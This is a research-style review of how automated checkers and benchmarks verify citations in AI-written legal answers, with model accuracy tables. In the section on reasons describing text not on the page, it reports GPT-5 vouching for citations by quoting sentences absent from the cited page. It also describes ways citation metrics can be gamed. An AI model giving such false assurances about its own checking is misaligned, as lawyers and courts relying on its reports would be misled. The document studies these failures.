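It is often unclear from a citation's position how much text it covers. *ALiiCE* (2024) illustrates this with a sentence about cups made of glass and plastic. Three citations at the end might support the whole sentence or only the part about plastic. If the writer puts one citation after "glass" and two after "plastic", a program can use the sentence's grammar to match each citation to its claim. But most models in the study, including GPT-4, seldom put citations in the middle of a sentence.

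Writers also commonly explain a rule over several sentences and cite the source once at the end. A checker that attaches the citation only to the last sentence will report the earlier ones as uncited, even if the source supports them all. If it attaches the citation to every sentence, it may report that the source fails to support a remark the writer never meant to attribute to it.

Verma avoids this choice by giving the automated judge the whole paragraph with one citation marked, along with the content of the cited document or pages. The judge then infers what the citation is for. The paragraph doesn't have to be split, so the context stays intact. However, the method only judges citations, so claims without one are never checked.

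Some claims are harmless without a citation. "The lease ended in March" is a fact from the client and needs no legal authority, but a claim about a legal deadline does. *L-MARS* separately labels claims with no citation, citations that can't be reached, and sources that don't support the claim. This helps the reader, who has to find a source for an uncited claim but reconsider a claim that its source doesn't support.

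### Obtaining the passage and giving a verdict

A citation to a statute usually leads to one section, but a case citation without a pinpoint leads to a whole opinion. A checker that is given only a short excerpt may miss an exception a few paragraphs later, while one that is given too much text may accept a wrong pinpoint because the right text is nearby. AtomCite, by Qian and colleagues, bases the verdict only on the cited page and uses the neighboring pages to suggest a corrected page number.

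Scanned documents are also harder to check, because software that converts images to text can lose stamps, handwriting and the layout of tables. One model in the AtomCite study accepted at most 72.6% of the sound citations when it had only the converted text, but accepted 90.4% when it was also given the page image. Court opinions are often available as clean text, so this problem probably matters more for contracts and exhibits.

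If a search doesn't find *Cole*, the source might be invented or it might be missing from the database. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mark a real source as unverifiable when the database doesn't include it.

A sample record from GANDR shows how a correct verdict can still mislead. The question was whether a contract addressed who owns intellectual property from a joint marketing arrangement. The program listed six claims, each with a cited clause, a verdict and a reason. It marked "Either party may terminate for material breach" as partly supported, because the clause mentioned breach but did not specify "either party".

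The checker marked only one claim as unsupported. This claim, that the agreement does not address ownership of intellectual property, was the answer to the question, and it was cited to a clause on revenue sharing. No single clause could support it, because confirming that the agreement omits a topic requires checking the whole agreement. The checker was right that the cited clause did not support the claim, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the answer was wrong.

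### Turning verdicts into a score

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE with two scores that later researchers adapted. They treated each sentence as one claim and used an entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another, as the automated judge. Let C be the set of passages that a sentence s cites, and let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P together entail s, and 0 otherwise. Then:

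citation recall of s = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

citation precision of a passage c = 1 if s has a citation recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A passage c is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence s alone (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other passages support s without it (φ(C without c, s) = 1). Citation recall is averaged over the answer's sentences, and citation precision is averaged over its citations. These scores measure the quality of the answer, unlike the recall and precision defined earlier, which measure how well a checker performs.

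LegalCiteTrust, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, scores only the citations. Its trust score for a report with N citations is:

trust = (1/N) × Σ (E × F × A)

E, F and A are the scores for existence, fidelity and applicability (support), each between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies them, so an invented source scores 0 however well it seems to fit. If the system cannot judge fidelity or applicability, it enters a 1 for that factor, so a missing judgment does not lower the score.

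Here are the scores for the landlord answer, assuming that every verdict is right:

| Claim | Citation | Citation recall | Citation precision | E × F × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day deadline | Section 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Double the deposit | Section 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Houses and apartments | *Avery* | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Houses and apartments | *Booth* | (same sentence) | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
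| Waiver in writing | Section 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Small claims court | *Cole* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole answer** | | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3.25/6 = 0.54 |

The totals are close, but ALCE and LegalCiteTrust score individual claims differently. ALCE gives full marks to the claim citing the repealed Section 16, because entailment depends only on the text, while LegalCiteTrust takes off half. The claim that omits the bad-faith condition gets no credit under ALCE and a quarter under LegalCiteTrust, which counts the omission against both fidelity and applicability.

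ALCE also marks *Avery* as irrelevant because *Booth* alone is enough to support the claim, although a lawyer might reasonably cite both. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly penalizes this kind of partial support. That may be one reason ALCE agreed with human graders less on citation precision (a kappa of 0.53) than on citation recall (0.70).

The methods differ most when a writer removes citations. Deleting the citation to *Cole* but keeping the sentence leaves citation recall at 0.60 and raises trust to 3.25/5, or 0.65. Deleting every citation lowers citation recall to 0 and raises trust to 1.0, for reasons explained below.

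Another easy way to inflate ALCE's citation scores is to answer each question with the first two sentences of the top search result and cite that result. When Gao and colleagues tried this, both citation scores came to 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. Citation scores therefore need to be paired with a separate measure of answer quality.

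A stricter method passes an answer only if every citation is sound, so the landlord answer would fail. In GANDR, Qian and colleagues apply part of this rule. An answer must reach the right conclusion, contain at least one citation, and cite only passages that the search returned. A model with a simple prompt reached the right conclusion on 57.3% of 185 legal questions, but only 38.4% of its answers also met the citation requirements. These requirements don't test whether the passages support the claims, and adding that test would reduce the number of answers that pass.

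### Matching the parts of a legal argument

The scores above treat a legal argument like any other text. *CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese legal questions, instead divides the argument into a major premise (the statute or precedent), a minor premise (the facts and the person's acts) and a conclusion (the legal result).

One example concerns a thief who injured a man who had come to the building to post flyers. According to the answer, this was theft and intentional injury, but not the kind of robbery that a theft becomes when the thief turns to violence. The answer cites an article of the Criminal Law on intentional injury and three precedents, one each for the concealment of stolen goods, the violence and the conclusion about robbery.

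When a sentence cites a statute, a legal language model called DISC-LawLLM scores how far the cited article entails the sentence. When it cites a precedent, another model, Qwen2, first extracts the circumstances, the illegal acts and the legal decision from both the case and the sentence. DISC-LawLLM then compares the case and the sentence on each part, giving three scores. A precedent with similar facts but the opposite result should score well on the first two and badly on the third, so a lawyer could see where the citation fails.

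Zhang and colleagues tested both stages against human annotators. When Qwen2 sorted the clauses of cases into the three parts, its agreement with the annotators had a kappa of 0.79 on 100 sampled questions. For the entailment scores, kappa was 0.69 on 50 questions.

Entailment is an awkward test for facts, however, because a precedent about other people cannot entail that this thief used violence. Its relevance depends on whether the two situations are alike in legally important ways. The scores for circumstances also barely varied. All 15 combinations of model and method in the practitioner set scored between 66.3 and 69.5 out of 100, including those where the model saw no sources while writing.

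The scores also don't show how well a model selects its own citations, because a separate program adds them. The program attaches each statute to the most similar sentence, and it adds the most similar precedent to each sentence that contains a legal term or entity, so a low score may mean that the program's matches were poor.

### What LegalCiteTrust found

Li and colleagues started with 13,622 Chinese legal research documents and kept the 72 that cited at least one case and at least five statutes or other rules. They turned these into research tasks, each with a main question and subtopics. Seven systems wrote a report on every task. Three were general models (GPT-5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.6 Plus), two were agents that research in several steps (Deli_DR and Qwen_DR), and two were legal products (Deli LegalAI and Farui).

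Besides trust, each report received a score for coverage of the required points and one for richness of evidence, meaning how much statutory and case authority it offered. Li and colleagues call the latter "Support", but a source can count toward it without backing the claim it is attached to. The final score, which can range from 0 to 2, is:

final = (coverage + richness of evidence) × trust

| System | Citations per report | Coverage | Richness of evidence | Trust | Final |
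|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deli_DR | 11.4 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 11.7 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek | 8.5 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Deli LegalAI | 7.9 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Qwen_DR | 19.2 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Farui | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The final scores of the top six systems are too close to rank with confidence from only 72 tasks. A legal expert reviewed 837 of the automatic judgments and chose the same label about 90% of the time (average kappa 0.82). This expert had led the refinement of the grading rules, so the agreement mainly shows that the automatic grader applied those rules as intended.

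A report with no citations gets a trust score of 1.0 because trust measures only the reliability of the citations a report contains. It has no richness of evidence, so its final score equals its coverage. The lack of richness only partly offsets the perfect trust score. An uncited report with coverage of 0.90 would get a final score of 0.90, slightly above Qwen_DR's average.

Citations raise the final score only if trust is greater than coverage divided by the sum of coverage and richness. With coverage of 0.90 and richness of 0.30, trust has to exceed 0.75. Farui's final score is low mostly because its coverage is low, and perfect trust would have raised the score only to about 0.43.

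Averaging by report can also hide bad citations. Farui's existence score is 0.94 when every report counts equally, but 0.66 when every citation to a statute counts equally. This suggests that most of the bad citations were in a few reports with many citations.

Li and colleagues then gave Qwen3.6 Plus different search tools. Its trust score was 0.774 with no search and 0.795 with a search of statutes and other rules. Adding case search lowered trust to 0.743 but raised richness of evidence from 0.34 to 0.49 and the final score from 0.97 to 1.03. Case citations across the 72 reports rose from 2 to 146. Scores for statutes hardly changed, so the new case citations probably explain most of the fall in trust. About a fifth of them failed the existence check, though some may have been real cases missing from the database. The 95% confidence intervals for the two trust scores overlap slightly,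 so the size of the fall is uncertain.

In another experiment, a language model revised the reports written with statute and case search. In one version it used only the results of the existence check, and in the other it used the results of the existence, fidelity and applicability checks.

| | No revision | Existence only | Full revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.888 |
| Richness of evidence | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
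| Final | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Statute citations | 849 | 751 | 748 |
| Case citations | 146 | 104 | 74 |

Removing sources that could not be found left many misused ones in place. The average applicability score for cases fell from 0.83 to 0.76 after this existence-only revision, while full revision raised it to 0.95. This is good evidence that checking for existence alone is not enough. The gain from full revision probably overstates the improvement in quality, because the reviser received feedback based on the same criteria used for scoring. Part of the gain also came from cutting about half of the case citations. Li and colleagues do not report how often the reviser removed a citation but left the claim.

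### The effect of length

Across nine systems and search settings, excluding Farui, those with more citations per report had lower trust scores (rank correlation −0.92). Li and colleagues point out that more citations create more opportunities for error, but trust is an average, so extra citations lower it only if they are worse than the others. Uncited reports score 1.0, which may also have raised the trust scores of systems that cite little. Four of the nine settings used the same underlying model, so the correlation is weak evidence of a general pattern.

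Length does reduce the chance that an answer is entirely free of errors. If each citation is sound with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with n citations has no bad ones with probability pⁿ. For 20 citations, about the average in a Qwen_DR report, and p = 0.97:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Only about 54% of such answers with 20 citations would be free of error, compared with 86% of those with 5 citations and 22% of those with 50. The average citation is equally good in all three cases, so an average such as trust would not show the difference. For 95% of 20-citation answers to be free of error, each citation would need a probability of about 0.997 of being sound, or roughly one error in 390 citations.

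Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since one misreading of the question may lead to several wrong sources. If each citation still has a 3% chance of being bad, the share of 20-citation answers with no errors could range from 40%, if no answer contains more than one error, to 97%, if each answer's citations are either all good or all bad. Farui's results suggest some clustering, in which case a lawyer who finds one bad citation has more reason to suspect the rest of that answer.

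## How well automated checkers detect unsupported citations

A checker that starts from a brief or a generated answer has to look up each cited case, open it and find the relevant page before it can assess the citation. That search can fail even if the checker reads well, because the case may be missing from the database or its text may lack page numbers. A checker that is given the cited page or opinion can skip this search and only needs to judge whether the text supports the claim.

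Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, mostly by planting errors in legal writing and counting how many the models flag. The newest models tested include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scores may understate what current systems can do.

### Early methods

In 2024, the cheaper methods of comparing a legal answer with its sources did little better than guessing. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) tested how well different methods could decide whether an answer was grounded in the retrieved documents. The test started with answers that GPT-4 had written for Casetext, a legal research product, and that legal professionals had checked against the documents. GPT-4o then made small changes to these answers. In one, it changed the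 point at which a party's duty to preserve evidence can end from when the party no longer expects litigation to when the party files a motion to dismiss.

The researchers scored the methods by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for finding bad answers and the F1 for finding good ones. The hypothetical checker from the first section, with 80% recall and 67% precision, has an F1 of 0.73 for bad citations and 0.92 for good ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.83. When half the answers are bad, random guessing scores about 0.5.

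On 316 test answers, two methods that compared wording scored 0.38 and 0.49. An answer altered to contain errors keeps nearly all of its original words, so it still closely resembles the source. Ready-made entailment models scored between 0.51 and 0.60. Asking GPT-4o directly whether the answer was grounded scored 0.755, although GPT-4o had also written the errors. The best method, at 0.774, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the claims in the documents and in the answer, then compare the two lists. In a separate timing test, this method took about 26 seconds per answer, compared with about 2 seconds for asking GPT-4o directly.

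### When the checker has the cited page

Verma tested newer models on citations from US court opinions and Supreme Court briefs. The original citations served as the good ones, and Verma made bad ones at three levels of difficulty:

- Easy. The new citation leads to a case from an unrelated document.
- Medium. The new citation leads to another case cited earlier in the same opinion, which often concerns similar law. The briefs have no medium level because that collection leaves out the preceding paragraphs.
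- Hard. The case stays the same and only the pinpoint page changes.

The automated judge received the paragraph along with the cited page, or with the whole opinion if the citation had no pinpoint. It had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

Verma tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caught 93–100% of the easy errors and 74–93% of the medium ones, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs. The table shows results for seven of the configurations, rounded to whole percentages.

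| Model | Medium errors caught, opinions | Wrong pages caught, opinions | False positive rate, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False positive rate, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 61 | 35 | 80 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 56 | 12 | 77 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 49 | 16 | 64 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 90 | 60 | 13 | 82 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 44 | 8 | 65 | 19 |
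| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 | 37 | 4 | 54 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 56 | 11 | 83 | 12 |

GPT-4o had the highest recall for wrong pages in court opinions, but it also flagged about a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely flagged a valid citation, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. Part of the difference between models is therefore how readily they flag any citation. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, improved detection more clearly. It raised GPT-5.4's recall for wrong pages by 11 points on opinions and 18 points on briefs, and the model's false positive rate fell slightly.

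Every model caught a larger share of the wrong pages in briefs than in opinions. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to detect, but did not test this. The briefs had only 145 pinpoint citations, compared with 1,074 in the opinions, so a gap of a few points between two models on briefs is weak evidence that one is better.

Some of the planted errors may not be errors, because a court can state the same rule on several pages and an altered page number may still point to a page that supports the claim. Three legal analysts labeled samples and agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Mislabeled items could account for many of the best models' misses on briefs, but they are unlikely to explain the results on opinions, where every model missed at least 39% of the wrong page numbers.

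A wrong page number is usually a minor mistake. The test is useful mainly because it shows what a model does when given text from the right case that does not support the claim.

### Reasons that describe text not on the page

In one of the hard examples, a federal appeals court discussed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which concerns warnings in documents for investors. The court quoted *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* to say that the doctrine merely reflects the need to analyze statements in context. The quoted words are on page 364, but Verma changed the cited page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City.

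GPT-5 accepted the citation. It wrote that the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in its context, and it quoted a sentence to that effect, but the sentence does not appear on page 371. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

GPT-5 made a similar mistake with *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, a Supreme Court case on age discrimination. It wrote that the cited page "expressly states" that a plaintiff must prove that age was the but-for cause of the employer's action. The correct page for that rule is three pages earlier. GPT-5 may have drawn on its training data about the case, or it may have repeated the claim it was supposed to check. It gave a similar assurance for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted.

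Verma concludes that the models often treat a shared topic as support. One of the few easy errors that a model missed fits this explanation. A brief quoted *Wesberry v. Sanders* on the power of courts to review congressional districts. The model accepted a random replacement, *Bartlett v. Strickland*, which also concerns districting but deals with the Voting Rights Act and does not contain the quotation.

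A simple text search could have caught many of these errors. Most of the hard examples included a direct quotation, and when GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for one of those examples, the page lacked the quoted words 92% of the time. The search would need to allow for brackets, ellipses and quotations that continue onto the next page, but it would not accept a page just because it covered the same topic.

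### Why a stricter prompt also caused more false alarms

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, instructing the model to reject a citation if the quoted words were not in the supplied text, and to check that the text supported the claim, not just that the case was about the right subject. The model was to write that a page "expressly states" something only if the words or a close paraphrase were there. Verma also added an example of a wrong page from the right case.

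Recall for wrong pages rose for every model, by 10–28 points on opinions and 7–36 points on briefs. GPT-5's recall rose by 14 points when the passage contained a direct quotation and by 11 points when it did not, so the gain did not come only from looking for missing quotations.

The false positive rate also rose for every model, by 1–25 points, because the prompt applied to good citations as well as bad ones. A valid citation can fail a strict check if, for example, the writer shortened the quotation or the page supports the claim only by implication.

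Verma's view is that the prompt made the models more skeptical but not more selective. This fits some models better than others:

| Model | Change in recall, opinions | Change in false positive rate, opinions | Change in recall, briefs | Change in false positive rate, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +19 | +25 | +16 | +25 |
| GPT-5 | +13 | +5 | +14 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15 | +1 | +23 | +2 |

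With the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly just flagged more citations, whether or not they were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 caught many more citations to the wrong page with hardly any extra false alarms, so the prompt did help it tell good citations from bad. It still caught only 52% of the citations to the wrong page of a court opinion.

In a smaller experiment, Verma replaced the cited case with one that it had distinguished or criticized, so the new case was closely related but didn't support the claim. With the original prompt, models caught 68–100% of these substitutions. Each model caught a larger share of them than of the wrong pages in court opinions, although Verma suggests that the substitutions may be even harder to detect. The sets had at most 37 citations each, so the exact figures are uncertain. For some models, false alarms were a bigger problem than missed substitutions. GPT-4o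 rejected about three-quarters of the valid citations in these sets, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected none.

### When the checker has the whole opinion

Models did much better in a test of claims about whole opinions. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions from New York's highest court. A language model wrote the claims in the style of the explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. A quarter of the claims are supported by the opinion, half contradict it, and a quarter describe something it does not contain. The seven models had to sort the claims into these three groups.

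Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, five other models got 90–95%, and Llama 3.3 70B got 81%. If any answer other than "supported" counts as a flag, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 96.5% of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones.

The models detected contradictions more reliably than missing content. On average, they accepted 4.3% of claims that contradicted the opinion but 15.4% of claims that described something absent from it. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the claims about absent content. The models did worst on claims that added a relevant precedent the opinion never cited, classifying only 72% correctly on average. They also had some trouble telling the court's decision from a dissent. Average accuracy was 86% when a claim attributed the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse, compared with 97% when a claim changed the conditions of a rule.

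These scores are compatible with Verma's because the task was easier. The models could look for support anywhere in the opinion instead of checking a particular page. They were also given each claim on its own, while Verma's models had to work out which claim in a paragraph the citation was for. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a further advantage because Demir and Canbaz had used it to extract the lawyers' explanations on which they based the test claims.

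Some labels are also stricter than a lawyer's reading would be. One claim is that an appeal involved a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The opinion mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offense. Demir and Canbaz count the claim as unsupported because the description does not appear in the opinion. The models often accepted the claim, and many New York lawyers probably would too. But the researchers have good reason to worry about models that fill gaps from memory, because the remembered information may come from a different case or an outdated statute.

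Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. But a simple majority vote might not help much. On 158 claims (4.7%), at least four models were wrong, while Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on about 3%. It may be better to send a claim to a human reviewer whenever the models disagree.

Planted errors may differ from those that research tools actually make. In the Princeton thesis *Fact or Fiction?*, five models checked real answers from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The thesis describes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as reliable automated judges, and they did much better than the other three, all Llama models. Verma's results are a reason for caution about GPT-4o, which flagged 35% of the valid citations in opinions and 51% of those in briefs.

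### When the checker has to find the source

Liu and colleagues tested the whole process, including the search. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, about a quarter of which are bad. Of the excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was available. The researchers planted errors of the five types described earlier in half of these. The other 300 excerpts are descriptions of a case's holding written by language models, and 258 of them are wrong. The researchers used 390 excerpts for the final test.

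The checker is an agent, meaning a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. It can look up a citation on CourtListener, search that site by keyword, search the web, open an opinion, search within it and read selected lines. After each action, the agent updates a record that marks every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt as correct, hallucinated or pending. Each check ends after at most 30 steps. Liu and colleagues also tried an agent of a different design, but it lost track of its decisions in long searches.

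One excerpt attributed two quotations to pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. GPT-5 first looked up the citation with page 608 and found nothing. It then tried page 599, where the opinion begins, and found the case. The text contained both quotations but had no page numbers. GPT-5 marked the quotations as correct and left the page numbers pending without flagging them. A checker that stopped after the first lookup might have reported a real case as invented.

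Liu and colleagues also gave the excerpts to the models without search tools, and ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with access to the web and CourtListener.

| Model | Precision with search (%) | Recall with search (%) | Precision without search (%) | Recall without search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 36.9 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 76.1 | 62.8 | – | – |
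| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | 65.0 | 45.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 66.9 | 25.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1 | 55.1 | 14.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 35.1 |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. At these rates, in a set of excerpts with 100 errors, GPT-5 would miss about 16 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would miss about 37 and raise about 20. Claude Code had a higher F1 (0.69 vs. 0.55), but F1 weights precision and recall equally. A lawyer about to file a brief might prefer GPT-5 and accept the extra reading, because a missed error could lead to sanctions. A court clerk who screens many filings might prefer Claude Code. Both would have lower precision on real briefs with fewer bad citations. The two agents also ran on different software, so the results don't compare the models alone.

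Search raised recall for all five models tested with and without it, but lowered precision for three of them. Without search, a model has to rely on its memory and on inconsistencies in the excerpt, and models recall legal citations poorly. The technology company Phala reports that in LegalCiteBench, a test built from 1,000 US court opinions, the best model scored 75.59 out of 100 at detecting citation errors but only 6.80 at retrieving the right citation.

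### Results by type of error

A database lookup can reveal an invented citation or a mismatched case name, while the other three types require the text of the opinion, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains. Recall in the LePhantomCite tests mostly followed that division:

| Type of error | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code (%) | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
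|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mismatched case name | 100.0 | 83.8 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Misquotation | 95.2 | 71.7 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2 | 66.4 | 48.9 | 60.3 |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 52.8 | 3.6 | 50.9 | 18.9 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, wrong pages were harder to detect than misrepresented content for five of the six agents, although the paper concludes that misrepresented content is the hardest type for all systems. The exception, Qwen3.6-27B, did two points worse on misrepresented content. Misrepresentation is still the more serious problem. GPT-5 missed about one in six of these errors, and Claude Code missed a third.

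The low scores for wrong pages are partly due to missing data. Many free copies of opinions lack the page numbers that commercial publishers use, and 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had either no page numbers or no usable text. An agent that can't check a page and leaves it pending, as GPT-5 did with *Mohawk*, will miss the error if the page is wrong. Better data would help, but Verma's models had the text of the cited page and still missed many wrong pages.

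The scoring was also generous because it counted a flag as correct if the flagged text contained the planted error or was part of it, whatever the agent thought was wrong. An agent that reported a real case as invented could therefore get credit for finding a wrong page number.

Stronger models used a larger share of their actions for reading. Searching and reading opinions made up 38.9% of GPT-5's actions. Qwen3-8B used nearly half of its actions to look up citations and less than a fifth to read the opinions it found.

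GPT-5 also wasted many steps. In 39.7% of excerpts it looked up the same citation more than once, often because it had reached a dead end and did not conclude that the citation was false. In 8.2% it searched again, in slightly different words, for something it had already found in an opinion, and when the second search failed it sometimes treated the earlier result as doubtful. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of excerpts, and running out of steps accounted for 36.7% of the errors it missed. A higher limit might therefore improve recall, at a greater cost.

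Checking a whole brief would take more work than checking an excerpt. The median excerpt had two citations, and GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

### Real cases that the database lacks

The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Many use numbers assigned by Westlaw or LexisNexis instead of a volume and page. An agent that treats a failed lookup as proof that a citation is made up will flag all 132. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87, Qwen3.6-27B flagged 82, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14.

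GPT-5 often looked for other evidence. One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, which CourtListener did not recognize. GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document citing the case by the same number. A later Google Scholar search found nothing, but GPT-5 correctly decided that this did not show the case was invented. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 pending.

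Claude Code instead searched for the opinion by its content. This avoided most of the false alarms but did not confirm the Westlaw or LexisNexis number, so a citation with the right case name and the wrong number could pass.

Some apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs. GPT-5 flagged "Plyer v. Doe", which should be *Plyler v. Doe*, and a volume number of 216 that should be 276. One brief quoted "so theoretical and broad", but the source has "so abstract and sweeping". Liu and colleagues corrected the benchmark's labels to count these as errors. They looked for such mistakes only among GPT-5's flags, so the corrections may have raised its score slightly.

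### An audit attached to each answer

A checker can also be part of the tool that writes the answer. In GANDR, a system by Qian and colleagues, a drafter writes the answer from eight retrieved passages and a critic audits its claims in a separate session. The critic does not see the drafter's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot influence the audit. But both use the same model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B, so the critic may still miss the drafter's errors.

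The critic labels each claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited, and the reader receives these labels with the answer. Whether the system releases the answer depends on a simple program that checks its structure, such as whether its five parts appear in the right order, and not on the labels. This is why the system released the contract answer described earlier even though the audit had marked its main conclusion as unsupported.

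In 925 runs, 912 drafts passed the structural check on the first attempt. The other 13 failed all three attempts despite being rewritten, and the system returned them marked as failures.

GANDR reached the right conclusion and met the citation requirements on 70.8% of the 185 test questions, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative that used the same model. Qian and colleagues attribute the higher score to the drafter's instructions and the release rule, not the audit. The search index already contained the legal text relevant to the questions, so the result does not show how GANDR would perform in open-ended research.

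The audit was fairly good at finding claims that needed attention. Qian and colleagues compared it with two law-trained reviewers on 131 claims that both reviewers had labeled the same way. Counting every label except "supported" as a flag, they found a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.84. They had sampled equal numbers of claims from each of the audit's four labels, so precision would be lower in answers where most claims are sound. Leaving out the claims on which the reviewers disagreed probably also made the test easier.

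The audit's exact labels were much less reliable, matching the reviewers' labels only 46% of the time. A flag is therefore a reason to open the source, but its label does not reliably show whether the claim is partly supported, unsupported or attached to the wrong source.

Qian and colleagues also tested a version of the system that sent a draft back for rewriting unless the audit approved at least 95% of its claims. Almost every draft failed, and the rewrites were often worse than the originals. The share of answers that were correct and met the citation requirements fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. An audit that makes this many mistakes is more useful for showing a lawyer which claims to check first than for deciding which answers to release.

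## What human reviewers find, and how far they agree

Researchers test automated checkers against human labels, and the best-known error rates for legal research tools also come from human reviewers. But reviewers can miss a bad citation, reject a good one or interpret the grading rules differently. Their results depend on what they could see while grading.

### How Magesh and colleagues graded answers

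Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before the main tests in 2024, so they could not later select questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice tests. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or time, for example because federal appeals courts disagreed or a recent ruling had changed the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels.

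One of three graders labeled each answer. A fourth person labeled a sample of 48 answers, using only the written instructions and without seeing the first labels. The two labels matched for 41 of the 48, the 85.4% agreement mentioned earlier. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. The comparison covers only the final label for the whole answer. Two graders could both call an answer hallucinated while objecting to different sentences, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on individual citations.

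The instructions settled many points on which graders might otherwise have disagreed. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, even if the statement was irrelevant to the question. A citation counted as support if the cited document itself cited a suitable source. For questions with a false premise, "I cannot find any information on this topic" counted as a correct answer, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counted as a refusal.

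Some of these rules affected the hallucination rate. For example, an answer might say in one sentence that courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence and in the next that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with only *Obergefell* cited at the end. Under the instructions, the first sentence is uncited, so the answer is incomplete. A grader who assumed the citation was meant for both sentences would have called the answer a hallucination.

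### The results, and how the vendors replied

The table shows the results as percentages of all 202 questions. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 63 | 17 | 46 |
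| GPT-4, without search | 49 | 8 | 43 | 47 |

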